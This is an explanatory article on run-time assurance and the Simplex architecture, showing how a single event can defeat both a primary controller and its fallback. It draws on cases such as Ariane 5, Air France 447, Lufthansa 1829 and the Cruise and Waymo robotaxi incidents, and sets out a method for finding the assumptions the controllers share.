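# Common-mode assumption failures shared by primary and fallback controllers

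## What primary controllers, monitors and fallbacks take for granted

Run-time assurance is a method of keeping a machine safe while it is run by a controller that has not been fully verified. A monitor hands control to a simpler fallback controller when the primary one is about to do something dangerous. Versions of the method protect aircraft, cars, spacecraft and robot arms. Their shared weakness is that the two controllers often depend on the same sensors, physical model or data. A single change in the world can then make both controllers wrong at once, which is called a common-mode assumption failure.

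### The Simplex architecture

The standard form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. The system normally runs under a *primary controller* that is capable, often learned from data, and not fully verified. A *fallback controller* does less but has a proof of safety, and a *monitor* determines when to switch between them. The names for these components vary widely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists "recovery controller", "reversionary controller" and "safety controller" among the terms for the fallback alone.

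Simplex began as a way to upgrade the software of a running plant without stopping it. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a demonstration in which a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members put any bugs they liked into the control software. The control could get better but not worse, because the architecture took over from any program that misbehaved. The Boeing 777 applies the same idea. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, its secondary controller derives from the older control laws of the 747, and the aircraft under normal control should stay within the region where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

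The primary controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues recount how a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016 and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The turn that made the pilot pass out did not disable this fallback, because it runs on a computer.

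### A car and a wall

Take a car driving towards a wall. Driving software is the primary, and the fallback does one thing: it applies the brakes fully.

The *state* consists of two numbers, the distance to the wall and the speed. The computer cannot observe the state directly, so it works from a *state estimate* computed from sensor readings such as radar echoes and wheel rotation. It also needs a *plant model*, which describes how the state changes in response to commands (control engineers call whatever is being controlled the "plant"). In this example, the whole model is that full braking reduces the speed by 8 metres per second every second.

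Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The set of states in which nothing has gone wrong is therefore too large to be useful. The useful set is the smaller one from which the brakes can still stop the car in time. For distance d, speed v and braking deceleration a, these are the states where v² ≤ 2ad. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop. Once full braking starts inside this set, the car never leaves it. Control engineers call a set *invariant* if a given controller keeps the system in it for good, provided the assumed dynamics hold.

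### A guarantee with two ifs

The fallback is guaranteed to keep the system safe for as long as it runs, provided that its assumptions hold and it takes over while the system is inside its invariant set. An *assumption* here is a statement about the plant, the sensors, the environment or the data that must be true for the guarantee to hold.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves that its architecture always returns a safe action under three assumptions. First, the check that approves actions never approves an unsafe one. Second, there is a set of states from which the fallback can always find a safe action that keeps the system in the set, and the system starts in that set. Third, the safety software is operating within its stated validity constraints, so that the other two assumptions hold at the current state. The proof cannot establish whether those constraints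 hold on a particular road on a particular night.

On ice, the tyres can slow the car at only 2 m/s² instead of 8, and stopping from 20 m/s takes 100 metres. The fallback's code runs correctly and starts braking 25 metres from the wall, as its designers intended, but the car still hits the wall at about 17 m/s (62 km/h).

A false assumption invalidates the proof, but it doesn't always cause a crash. At 10 metres per second with 30 metres to go, the same car on the same ice stops in 25 metres, so it has enough room even though the assumption about friction is just as false.

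Engineers can establish some assumptions before the system goes into service. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives the switching rule from what each component assumes about its surroundings, and uses the guarantees of the other components to establish those assumptions. That works as long as another component can supply the guarantee, but none can guarantee the friction of a road. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that engineers cannot establish assumptions about the environment until the environment is fixed, which for a car means at the moment of braking. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, therefore write the condition for verified safety as a logical formula over the assumptions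 and estimate how likely each one is to hold while the system runs.

### What the monitor assumes

The monitor checks the second "if", and it relies on assumptions of its own. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the usual test, which considers every state the system could reach if the primary kept control for one more interval and the fallback ran from then on. If any of those states breaks a safety limit, the primary does not keep control for that interval. The test needs a correct current state and correct predictions of what will happen in the next interval and what the fallback will achieve afterwards.

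*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut, which is to shrink the fallback's invariant set by a margin and switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. The margin is calculated from the state's maximum rate of change and the time between checks. At 20 metres per second and ten checks a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor switches at 27 metres instead of 25. This is sound if the checks run ten times a second, but if the computer stalls for half a second, the car travels 10 metres, which exceeds the 2-metre margin.

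Now suppose the road is dry but the radar reads 10 metres too long. The monitor switches to the fallback when the radar reads 27 metres, but the true distance is 17, so the car hits the wall at about 11 metres per second. The fallback's own assumptions were all true, and full braking does not use the distance to the wall. An assessor who examined only those assumptions would have found nothing wrong.

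The monitor and the fallback share one thing, the plant model. Some monitors check whether the state is in a set that engineers computed in advance, and others simulate the fallback's manoeuvre at every step. Both methods rely on the model's braking figure, which is wrong on ice.

Wider margins would absorb some of this error, but a monitor that steps in too early annoys its users. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system's designers counted a recovery as nuisance-free only if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left, which leaves little room for a wrong assumption.

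### Common-mode assumption failure

An *invalidating event* is an event in the world that makes one or more assumptions false. In a *common-mode assumption failure*, one invalidating event falsifies assumptions that the primary needs and assumptions that the fallback or monitor needs.

The Simplex guarantee holds whatever the primary does, as long as the fallback's assumptions are true. When they are false, safety depends on how well the primary drives, so the primary's assumptions matter too. If ice makes the fallback's braking figure wrong but the driving software has noticed the ice and slowed down, the car doesn't need the fallback. The dangerous case is driving software that learned to drive on dry roads, because the ice then causes the emergency and also prevents the fallback from handling it.

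A common-mode assumption failure can occur while every component meets its specification, as on the ice. If a part such as a power supply breaks, a spare will help. The two categories overlap when a sensor that both controllers rely on breaks, because the assumption that its readings are accurate becomes false. For example, a failed inertial navigation unit could in principle make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, and it would also mislead a pilot in cloud whose attitude display drew on the same unit. The designers therefore block automatic recovery whenever a supporting subsystem has failed. Having no fallback is better than having a harmful one, but it leaves the pilot with a faulty display and no automatic recovery.

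A shared false assumption also differs from a coding error that is present in both programs. If both controllers call a library function with a sign error, the programs do not meet their specifications, and a verifier can find the mistake by comparing code with specification. Sha and colleagues warned in 1995 that running copies of a program on several computers provides no defence against errors of design or implementation, and they proposed diverse programs instead. Diverse programs help against a sign error but not against a wrong braking figure that both teams took from the same data sheet.

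### Three senses of independence

Engineers who call a fallback independent of the primary may mean different things by it.

*Logical independence* means that the two controllers share no assumptions. A reader can check this by comparing complete lists of their assumptions. *Causal independence* means that no single event can falsify at least one assumption of each controller. Checking this requires some knowledge of weather, wear, maintenance and whatever else acts on the system. *Statistical independence* means that the controllers' failures are uncorrelated, so the chance of both failing on a given occasion is the product of their individual chances of failing.

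Suppose both controllers in the car assume that gravity is within one per cent of 9.8 metres per second squared. Because they share this assumption, they are not logically independent. But the assumption is true everywhere a car can drive and no event will falsify it, so removing it from one controller would be wasted work.

A primary controller may assume a clear camera lens while its fallback assumes tyres that grip. The two assumptions share no words and would appear in different documents, perhaps in different departments. But a freezing night can make both false by putting frost on the lens and ice on the road.

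Assum, ptions can also be causally independent but statistically dependent. Suppose the primary controller fails when low sun shines into the camera, and the fallback fails when the road is icy. Neither event causes the other, and neither violates both controllers' assumptions, but both are more common in winter. Suppose also that half of all drives take place in winter, that each event occurs on one winter drive in ten, independently of the other, and that neither occurs in summer. Each controller then fails on one drive in twenty, and multiplying these rates predicts a double failure on one drive in 400. The true rate is twice that, one in 200, because both events occur only in winter, even though winter itself violates neither assumption.

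Operating records can also make correlated failures look uncorrelated. An event that causes both controllers to fail once in twenty years will probably not appear in five years of data.

Of the three senses, the causal one deserves attention first. Comparing lists of assumptions is easy, but it flags harmless shared assumptions, such as gravity, and misses common causes, such as a freezing night, that can break different assumptions at once. A numerical safety target ultimately requires a correlation, but there is seldom enough data on rare events to measure one, so engineers have to argue for a figure from what they know about causes.

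### Why isolated software is not enough

Simplex protects the fallback well against faults in the primary's software. In the 1995 design, each subsystem normally runs in its own area of memory, where a programming fault elsewhere cannot corrupt it. The fallback can also have a higher priority than the primary, so a runaway primary cannot starve it of processor time. Lui Sha later called the principle behind Simplex "using simplicity to control complexity".

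Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* uses sorting to show how a system can produce correct output without relying on its primary component. A fast sorting program that nobody can verify runs alongside a slow one that has been proved correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not alter them, and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be correct even if a human did the sorting in its place.

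This works because the list to be sorted is entirely in the computer's memory, whereas the plant a controller acts on is not. Sha notes that it may be impossible to tell whether a control command is correct, and that Simplex instead checks whether the state after the command would still be within the stability margin. That check needs a measured state and a plant model, and memory protection doesn't make either more accurate. The 1995 report explicitly assumes that the plant's states are observable. The people who sabotaged the pendulum's software could not harm the pendulum, but hanging a weight on it would have changed the plant for every controller at once. Physical damage can do the same, which is why *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) redesigned the fallback.

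In standard descriptions of Simplex, both controllers receive the same inputs. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes sending all necessary sensor data to both controllers, each of which computes its own output. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) defines the two controllers as different functions of the same state x, so an error in x affects both.

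A separate detector for the fallback is a real improvement, but it has limits. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, note that earlier Simplex designs do not directly address gross lapses in perception, such as an obstacle that a car's software never registers. Their fallback finds obstacles with a geometric algorithm on data from lidar, a laser range-finder, and they prove which obstacles it must detect. The proof assumes that every beam that meets a solid object within range comes back strongly enough to register. Fog, dust, smoke and rain can break this assumption. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts the range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold, so a 75-metre sensor would reach only 7.5 metres in haze and 75 centimetres in dense fog. The algorithm needs a ground point to start from, and in one of their two test set-ups the nearest beam meets the ground 6.7 metres out,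 so there it could not run in dense fog. Cameras also perform badly in fog, so the same weather can make both a camera-based primary and a lidar-based fallback fail, even though they use different sensors and algorithms.

*Synergistic Simplex* defines two functions as independent if no chain of dependence leads from one to the other. Lane detection and obstacle detection meet this definition, although both use the same sensor inputs. The definition is reasonable for the proof, which concerns faults that spread from one function to another, but an assessor cannot use it to estimate how often a dirty sensor will disrupt both.

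ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes *freedom from interference*, which means that a failure in one element does not cascade into another, from *independence*, which also rules out a common cause that makes both fail. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, argue that modular design alone establishes neither. They call for an analysis of timing, memory, communication and resources to address interference, and of sensors, preprocessing, hardware, data and tools to address common causes. They apply the common-cause requirement to Simplex too, where the safety a fallback adds depends partly on an argument about dependent failures that still has to be made.

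## What recorded failures show about shared assumptions

Investigators have traced accidents and near-accidents in several industries to assumptions shared by a primary system and its fallback. Six well-documented cases involve a rocket, three airliners and two fleets of driverless taxis. None had a textbook Simplex architecture. The fallback was a second computer in some cases and a protective function, a pilot or a remote operator in others. But in each case, something normally ran the machine, something else was supposed to keep it safe, and one event defeated the arrangement.

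### Identical computers

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which measured its attitude and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. One was active and the other ran in parallel as a standby. An on-board computer steered the engine nozzles using the active unit's data, and would switch to the standby if the active unit failed. The two units had identical hardware and software, and their design was practically the same as on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

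The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a software conversion of horizontal bias, which grows with the rocket's horizontal speed, from a floating-point number to an integer. The number was too large for the integer format, so the conversion failed. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

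Horizontal bias stayed within the software's range on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster early in flight, and the value overflowed. The inquiry board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial reference units.

The standby could not take over because, as Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp note in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (2023), it had shut down just before the active unit, for the same reason. BTW Media put the gap between the shutdowns at 72 milliseconds, or one data cycle. The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the on-board computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the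 airflow, and the boosters broke away.

The overflow alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The specification also required a unit to shut down its processor after any software exception. This rule is sensible for random hardware faults, since a spare is unlikely to develop the same fault at the same moment, but here it shut down two units that had no physical fault. The new trajectory made two of the design's assumptions false. Both units relied on horizontal bias staying in range, and the switching scheme relied on one unit continuing to run after whatever stopped the other.

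The calculation that failed belonged to a function that aligns the unit while the rocket stands on the pad, and it had no use in flight. On Ariane 4 the function kept running for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function, but the engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

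According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, a ground test would have exposed the failure if it had fed a unit simulated accelerometer signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory while a turntable rotated it. In the full simulations of the flight, software stand-ins replaced the real units, following a decision in 1992. The Board wanted most of its corrective measures in place before the next launch. It wrote that the units could have continued to send their best estimate of the rocket's attitude, and that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its operating limits. It also favoured presuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct, which reversed the project's view.

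Twenty-four years later, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 shut themselves down in a similar way. China Airlines flight 202 was landing at Taipei on 14 June 2020 when it lost the computers almost simultaneously, along with its ground spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers. The crew braked manually and stopped about 9 metres before the end of the runway, with 87 people on board.

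Each of the computers has two halves, one that computes commands and one that checks them. If the halves disagree by more than a threshold, the computer takes itself out of service. The Taiwanese investigators' findings, reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, explain how this check went wrong. The halves do not run exactly in step, and at touchdown they were unusually far apart, so they read different input values, as Daniels explained in *A real-world Byzantine failure* (2021). The pilot was using the rudder pedals just as the aircraft switched to its ground control law, and the rudder commands calculated by the first computer's two halves differed by more than the threshold. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, but their halves were also far out of step, and both failed the same way.

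The primary computer and both of its fallbacks each needed their two halves to run closely enough in time for their answers to be compared. The designers had also assumed that a disagreement meant a fault in one particular computer, and that the next computer would not have the same fault. Three computers that work independently are unlikely to all fail from a burnt-out circuit, but the same software can fail in all three under the same conditions. A month after the incident, an editorial in the Taipei Times (2020) reasoned that the computers were unlikely to fail together because they work independently, which is true only of the first kind of failure. The manual brake helped because it still worked without the three computers.

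Ashmore and colleagues report that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other observed failure of this type.

Engineers disagree about the proper repair. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) identifies the cause as the Byzantine Generals Problem, a classic computer science problem in which components must reach agreement even though some may receive conflicting information. Leslie Lamport described the problem in 1982, along with a solution and a proof, and Daniels argues that this solution would have prevented the incident. Driscoll (2021), replying to Daniels in an online discussion, had predicted that the official fixes would make a repeat less likely without removing the underlying problem.

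More than five years after the landing, the European aviation regulator EASA issued *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0208* (2025), which gave operators of the listed A330-941 aircraft, a newer variant, twelve months to install a new version of the flight control computers. The directive cites a triple failure at touchdown with the same root cause, but gives no details of the new design that would answer Driscoll's objection.

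### Sensors that fail in the same weather

Different software would not have helped on Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, because the trouble began in the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, concludes in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the speed on the standby instrument fell a few moments later.

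The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the flight control system rejected them, a reaction the Flight Safety Foundation describes as designed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to *alternate law*, a mode with fewer automatic protections. In the terms of run-time assurance, the autopilot was the primary and needed consistent airspeed readings. The comparison between the readings was the monitor, which worked, and the pilots were the fallback.

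The captain had left the cockpit eight minutes before the probes iced up. The two co-pilots made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and it had stalled by the time he returned, about a minute and a half after the icing began. It stayed stalled until it hit the sea, a little over four minutes after the icing began. All 228 people on board died.

The pilots had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither co-pilot called for it. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither had training in flying by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed readings.

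This makes the case less clear-cut than Ariane 5, where the overflow made it impossible for the standby unit to work. Here, a crew that recognised the problem could have kept flying. The ice removed a reading that pilots rely on just as it left them in manual control with fewer of the aircraft's protections. Relying on the crew as the fallback also assumed that any crew would recognise the loss of airspeed readings and apply the right procedure. That assumption was already false for this crew before takeoff, but this became apparent only when the ice formed.

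BEA made 41 recommendations, on subjects including pilot training, flight simulators, certification and cockpit ergonomics. Regulators also changed how the A330's automation handles bad airspeed data. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes new software that stops the autopilot from engaging while airspeed is unreliable. Some aircraft can now also show the pilots a speed calculated without the probes. An earlier directive, summarised by the US Department of Transportation, dealt with a harder situation, in which the airspeed sources give similar but erroneous data. The automation on Air France 447 could detect the fault because the readings disagreed, but comparing readings doesn't reveal a fault when the sensors are all wrong by the same amount.

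One recorded failure involved the three angle-of-attack vanes on Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it is too large, the wing stalls. The A321 has a protection function that lowers the nose when the measured angle passes a limit, and under this protection the pilot's stick can request only a restricted range of angles.

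According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German air accident investigation agency, all three vanes worked normally at take-off. About eight minutes later, at an outside temperature of −35 °C, two of them froze at about 4.5 degrees. That reading was at first below the limit that triggers the stall protection, but the limit falls as the aircraft's Mach number rises. At Mach 0.675 the limit was 4.2 degrees, so the protection activated even though the aircraft was not stalling.

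The co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, and the nose dropped. The co-pilot pulled the stick back by up to three-quarters of its travel, but this did not stop the drop, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, roughly 4,000 feet below where the dive began.

The third vane still worked, but the voting scheme was more likely to reject it than the two frozen ones. The flight computers compared each reading with the mean of all three and rejected any that was too far from it. If two vanes have frozen at 4.5 degrees and the true angle is 1.5 degrees, the mean is 3.5, so each frozen vane is 1 degree away from it and the good one is 2 degrees away. Whenever two sensors agree on a wrong value, the correct one is twice as far from the mean, and a threshold test will reject it first. On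 this flight the computers rejected the good vane about a minute after the dive began. They had not used it in their calculations before then either, because they took the angle from the first two sensors as long as both were available.

The captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level, and the autopilots would not engage. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off the third air data unit, the one connected to the good vane, if necessary. The crew switched it off, saw no change and switched it back on. Sixteen minutes later the technicians suggested that the other two vanes might have frozen. The crew then switched off the second unit, which put the aircraft into alternate law and disabled the protection. The stick returned to normal almost an hour after the dive.

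The autopilot and the stall protection both depended on the vanes, and the monitor assumed that two sensors in agreement were correct. Ice defeated both systems and the monitor at once, because the blocked vanes passed the monitor's check. The pilots had sound information, having confirmed the airspeed from their handbook's values for pitch and engine power, but they had to counteract the stall protection, their fallback, for most of an hour. Auto GCAS blocks its fallback when a supporting subsystem fails, but that approach works only if something detects the failure, and here the monitor did not. Investigators later had all three vanes examined at the manufacturer and found no damage or defect that would explain the blockage.

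On 8 December 2014, Airbus issued an emergency procedure that tells crews to switch off two of the three air data units, and EASA made it mandatory a day later. Airbus warned that without this step, even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the descent. The procedure reduces the aircraft's protection in order to remove a harmful fallback.

Similar blockages on other aircraft led Airbus to develop new monitoring software for the A330. According to the FAA, that software also missed some blockages, and regulators required another upgrade.

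### A wrong account of a collision

A fallback can also fail because the system's picture of its surroundings is wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her pinned between its wheels, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres), Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

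Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the cause. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car in the moments before the first collision. The errors began when the taxi itself hit her. Carrier Management (2024) lists three that led the taxi to continue: it failed to detect the woman's location, registered the impact on the wrong part of the vehicle, and had its own position wrong. The software classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

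After a crash, the taxi's fallback could either pull over or stay where it was. Pulling over makes sense after a glancing blow, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard to others. If someone is under the car, only staying still is safe. The choice depends on the state estimate, which has to include what the car hit and where that person or object is now. The ordinary driving software needs the same information before it can safely move the car. The collision made the estimate wrong, so neither the fallback nor the ordinary software could be trusted to move the car.

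Pulling over also relies on more assumptions than staying stopped. The system must correctly determine which side the impact was on, which lane the car is in, and that nobody is underneath. Cruise's taxi had already stopped, which was the less demanding fallback, but it then pulled over based on an estimate that the crash had just made unreliable.

Cruise recalled the software on 7 November 2023. It told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the collision detection subsystem could make a car try to pull over when it should stay put. The Californian authorities had already suspended the company's driverless permits in October. According to Cruise, one reason was their claim that it had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after. Koopman (2024) records that the company dismissed many of its leaders and then cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

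### A blackout and a queue

In San Francisco two years later, the shared weakness was outside the vehicles. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at or in the middle of junctions with their hazard lights blinking.

Waymo's driving software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If the software is uncertain how to proceed, the car stops and requests advice from remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these staff send the car a signal about the safest action without taking control of it, and the car typically then proceeds by itself.

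Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes Waymo's own explanation, given a few days later. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they occasionally asked for confirmation first. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers. The cars waited in streets that were already congested.

Stopping to request help is a reasonable fallback for a single car at a single broken light. It assumes that somebody is free to answer, and therefore that not too many other cars are requesting help at the same time. The blackout made that assumption false, along with the one built into the driving software, that it would rarely meet a dark signal it could not handle alone.

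Small changes in demand can have a large effect on such a queue. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and a normal evening brings 15, so every car gets a quick reply. If a blackout raises the number to 50, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait another 15 minutes, even though the staff are working as fast as before.

The backlog may be only part of the explanation. Experts who spoke to Axios before Waymo published its account suspected that the blackout had also cut the mobile phone connection between the cars and the staff. Smith raised the same possibility and suggested that the cars might also have rejected the advice they received. Photographs showed some robotaxis blocking others, so a reply to one car would not necessarily have freed it. If the phone network did fail, the case for a shared cause is even stronger,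 because the power cut that left the cars needing help would also have stopped them from reaching the staff.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, called this an "operational management failure" and told Fortune that it did not look like a software failure in the cars. He said the company could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The figure of 7,000 crossings gives his view some support, since the driving software evidently handled many dark signals. But without a count of the cars that got stuck and how long they waited, we cannot tell how often the software failed to handle them.

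Management and software also overlap. A car's software determines how readily it asks for confirmation, and therefore how much work a blackout creates for the staff. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo responded with a fleet-wide software update to handle power outages better. Still, an assessor who examined one car at a time would have missed the problem, because the overload appears only when hundreds of cars use the same fallback at once.

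Waymo suspended service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. San Francisco's mayor said some of the stopped cars had blocked emergency vehicles. Koopman pointed out that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

### Sorting the cases by what was shared

People investigated these six cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases reveal mechanisms but not rates. Nobody counts the flights on which two sensors froze together and thawed before it mattered, or the crashes after which a robotaxi correctly stayed put. Even the 8.7 million flight cycles of the A330 software are a poor basis for a rate, because the figure drew attention only after the computers had failed. Estimating how often two controllers fail together requires data collected regardless of outcome.

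The categories overlap a little. Pilot training mattered as much as the probes on Air France 447, and Lufthansa 1829 also involved a voting rule that all the flight computers followed.

| What was shared | Case | Invalidating event | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Ariane 5, 1996 | The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 | Corrective measures, most of them due before the next flight |
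| Software | China Airlines 202, 2020 | Pedal inputs at touchdown while the computers' halves were out of step | New computer version required on listed A330-941s |
| Sensor | Air France 447, 2009 | Ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes | 41 recommendations, including on training and certification |
| Sensor | Lufthansa 1829, 2014 | Two angle-of-attack vanes froze at nearly the same angle | Emergency procedure to disable the protection |
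| State estimate | Cruise, 2023 | A collision left a pedestrian under the car | Software recall |
| Outside infrastructure | Waymo, 2025 | A blackout darkened the signals and caused a surge of requests | Software update across the fleet |

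## Listing each controller's assumptions and finding the shared ones

In each of these six cases, investigators identified the shared assumption after something had gone wrong. An assessor can search for one earlier, while the design can still change. The search has five steps. The assessor lists what the primary, the monitor and the fallback each assume, draws a graph of their dependencies, marks any that two or more of them share, names the events that could make each assumption false, and looks for single events that defeat the whole arrangement.

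### Writing the assumptions down

Listing assumptions under fixed classes makes it harder to miss one. Eight classes cover most systems: sensors, the state estimate, physical parameters (such as mass and friction), disturbance bounds (such as the steepest slope or strongest wind the design allows for), actuators, timing and power, training data and simulators, and requirements. Requirements are on the list because a component can meet a requirement that is wrong. For example, engineers built both of Ariane 5's inertial reference units to a specification that left out the rocket's trajectory.

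Each listed assumption has to be specific enough that an event could make it false. "The brakes work" is too vague. "Full braking slows the car by at least 8 m/s², starting within 0.2 seconds of the command" is better, because the assessor can ask whether ice, leaking brake fluid or a slow computer would make it false.

The fallback is usually the easiest component to start with, because it comes with a proof that rests on stated conditions, but those conditions may be scattered. Bansal and colleagues' *Synergistic Simplex* numbers ten assumptions, but the assumption that the brakes work appears only in a passage of argument. Their earlier *Perception Simplex* states, in a paragraph about the scope of the work, the assumptions that messages between components never get lost and that data are always fresh.

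A learned primary controller has no proof that states its assumptions, so the assessor has to infer them from the weather, places and speeds in the recordings and simulator used to train it. For example, a driving network may need dry roads even though nobody documented that requirement. The resulting list is partly guesswork and may omit something the network relies on.

The assumptions behind the monitor's algorithms need to be listed too. NASA's *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) warns that an algorithm can make a system fail without any hardware fault or software bug if it relies on something the real system cannot provide, such as messages that always arrive in order. Software quality standards do not catch this mistake. NASA's remedy is to document the assumptions and review them by hand.

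### Drawing the graph and naming events

The assessor next draws a *dependency graph*, with arrows from each sensor, parameter, dataset or function to whatever relies on it. An *ancestor* of a component is anything from which a path of arrows leads to that component. A *common ancestor* is an ancestor of two or more components.

In the example of the car that brakes for a wall, one arrow might run from the tyre maker's data sheet to the braking figure of 8 m/s², and others from that figure to the monitor and the fallback. If the planner's training simulator used the same data sheet, the data sheet is a common ancestor of all three components, even though the planner contains no explicit braking figure.

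Existing system diagrams may not show the assumptions that controllers share. Spacecraft engineers divide avionics into *fault containment regions*, groups of components that one fault can disable together because they share hardware. NASA notes that engineers typically don't count data connections as shared resources when they draw these regions. Two computers can therefore be in separate regions even though both use readings from the same altimeter. NASA expects a later analysis of common causes to cover data flows as well as mechanical, thermal and electrical links.

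Ancestors have ancestors of their own, so the assessor needs a rule for when to stop tracing them. A reasonable rule is to stop at things that no foreseeable event can change, such as gravity, and to record the reason for stopping there.

The assessor also lists events, because marking common ancestors would miss an event that affects parts with no common ancestor. For example, a freezing night can put frost on the lens and ice on the road under the tyres. The assessor finds events in weather records, maintenance logs, incident reports and plans to use the system somewhere new, checks each event against every assumption, and then picks out those that would cause a common-mode assumption failure.

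### Fault trees and common mode analysis

Safety engineers often do this last step with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from an accident and works down to the faults that could cause it. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur, and an OR gate joins faults when any one of them is enough. A *minimal cut set* is a set of faults that together cause the accident but would not cause it if any one of them were missing.

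For the car to hit the wall, the planner must drive towards it too fast, and either the monitor must switch too late or the brakes must fall short. The minimal cut sets are therefore {planner, monitor} and {planner, brakes}. Each has two members because the fault tree represents the faults at its AND gate as separate events. But if ice causes both the planner's mistake and the brakes' shortfall, ice alone is enough to cause the crash, so it is a cut set with one member. The same is true of any event that defeats the planner and either the monitor or the brakes.

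The tree also needs a branch for a fallback that activates when it shouldn't, because the AND gate alone does not cover that case. On Lufthansa flight 1829, for example, the stall protection pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not stalling.

*Common mode analysis* is the aviation industry's method for checking whether faults that meet at an AND gate are independent. *Methodology for the Common Mode Analysis* (2007) starts with the gates and sorts them all into classes to reduce the work. The analysis matters because, under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent count as a single failure, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The FAA tells manufacturers to look for events that could damage "any system and an associated safeguard". Its examples of common causes include sensors that supply several systems, loss of power, mistakes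 in requirements and events outside the aircraft.

The current industry guide, ARP4761A, came out in December 2023. Analysts following it begin with the *independence principles*, the claims of independence that the safety assessment relies on. They adapt a general table of common causes into a project questionnaire covering areas such as design, manufacture and maintenance. Then they apply every question to every principle and record in a table what could go wrong and what prevents it.

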